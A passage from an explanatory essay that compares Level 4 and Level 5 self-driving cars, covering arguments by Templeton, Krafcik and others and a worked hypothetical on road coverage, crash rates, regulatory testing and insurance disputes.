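Templeton made the economic case against Level 5 on 4brad in 2018. He called it "a science fiction goal" that nobody truly planned to reach, because proving a car safe on every road brings diminishing returns. He would replace it with a domain such as "all paved roads". An inspector could check that limit easily, and the car could still make most journeys, though it would be no use to someone who lives on a dirt road and cannot drive.

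The best reason to want Level 5 is that it would serve people who cannot drive, since a Level 4 taxi cannot take them outside its domain. After driving his own Porsche up a winding mountain road to a restaurant, Krafcik told CNN that Level 5 was hardly necessary. A blind person could not have driven there, and no Waymo car in 2018 would have taken them.

The answer also depends on who owns the car. Brooks notes that "self-driving car" used to mean a family car that needed no driver, and now means a taxi service. Level 4 suits a taxi company well because it can choose to serve only profitable streets. A private owner has less choice about where to go. Tesla has begun inviting customers to buy the Cybercab for about $30,000 plus about $300 a month, but owners can use it only inside Tesla's geofences, so they cannot take it to visit a relative in a town outside them.

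A company that aims for Level 5 must still choose how to get there. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Tesla is still trying to take that route.

### A 99% system and a Level 5 system

In a hypothetical country with a million miles of public road, one company sells a Level 5 system and another sells a Level 4 system that covers 990,000 of those miles in any weather that people drive in. The second company publishes a map of the other 10,000 miles, which are mostly steep tracks and remote lanes and carry 0.1% of the country's traffic.

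Most riders would never notice the difference. But if 0.2% of the population lives on the excluded roads, 120,000 people cannot travel from their own front door in the Level 4 car. If the car has a steering wheel, those who can drive could drive the first two miles themselves, and the others would need a lift. For people who live elsewhere, the Level 4 car has the advantage that it can refuse an impossible trip at booking, because the exclusions are on the map, while the Level 5 car might not detect the problem until it is halfway up a hill.

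A regulator could test the Level 4 claim by checking a sample of the 990,000 miles and then trying to send the car onto the excluded roads, which it should refuse to enter. The Level 5 system has no excluded roads. To test it, the regulator would do best to concentrate on the 10,000 difficult miles, where the two claims differ, and to send licensed drivers along the same roads for comparison.

Suppose both systems crash once per million miles on ordinary roads, and the Level 5 system drives 0.1% of its miles on difficult ones. If it crashes 100 times as often on the difficult roads, its overall rate is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1 crashes per million miles, which is 10% higher. If it crashes 1,000 times as often there, its overall rate roughly doubles. An insurer would have no claims history to show which figure was closer, and might charge more to customers who live on such roads.

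The two systems would also lead to different disputes after a crash. If the Level 4 car had driven itself onto an excluded road, the map would show that it had left the area its maker had approved. With the Level 5 car, the insurer and the maker would have to argue about whether a typically skilled driver could reasonably have driven there.
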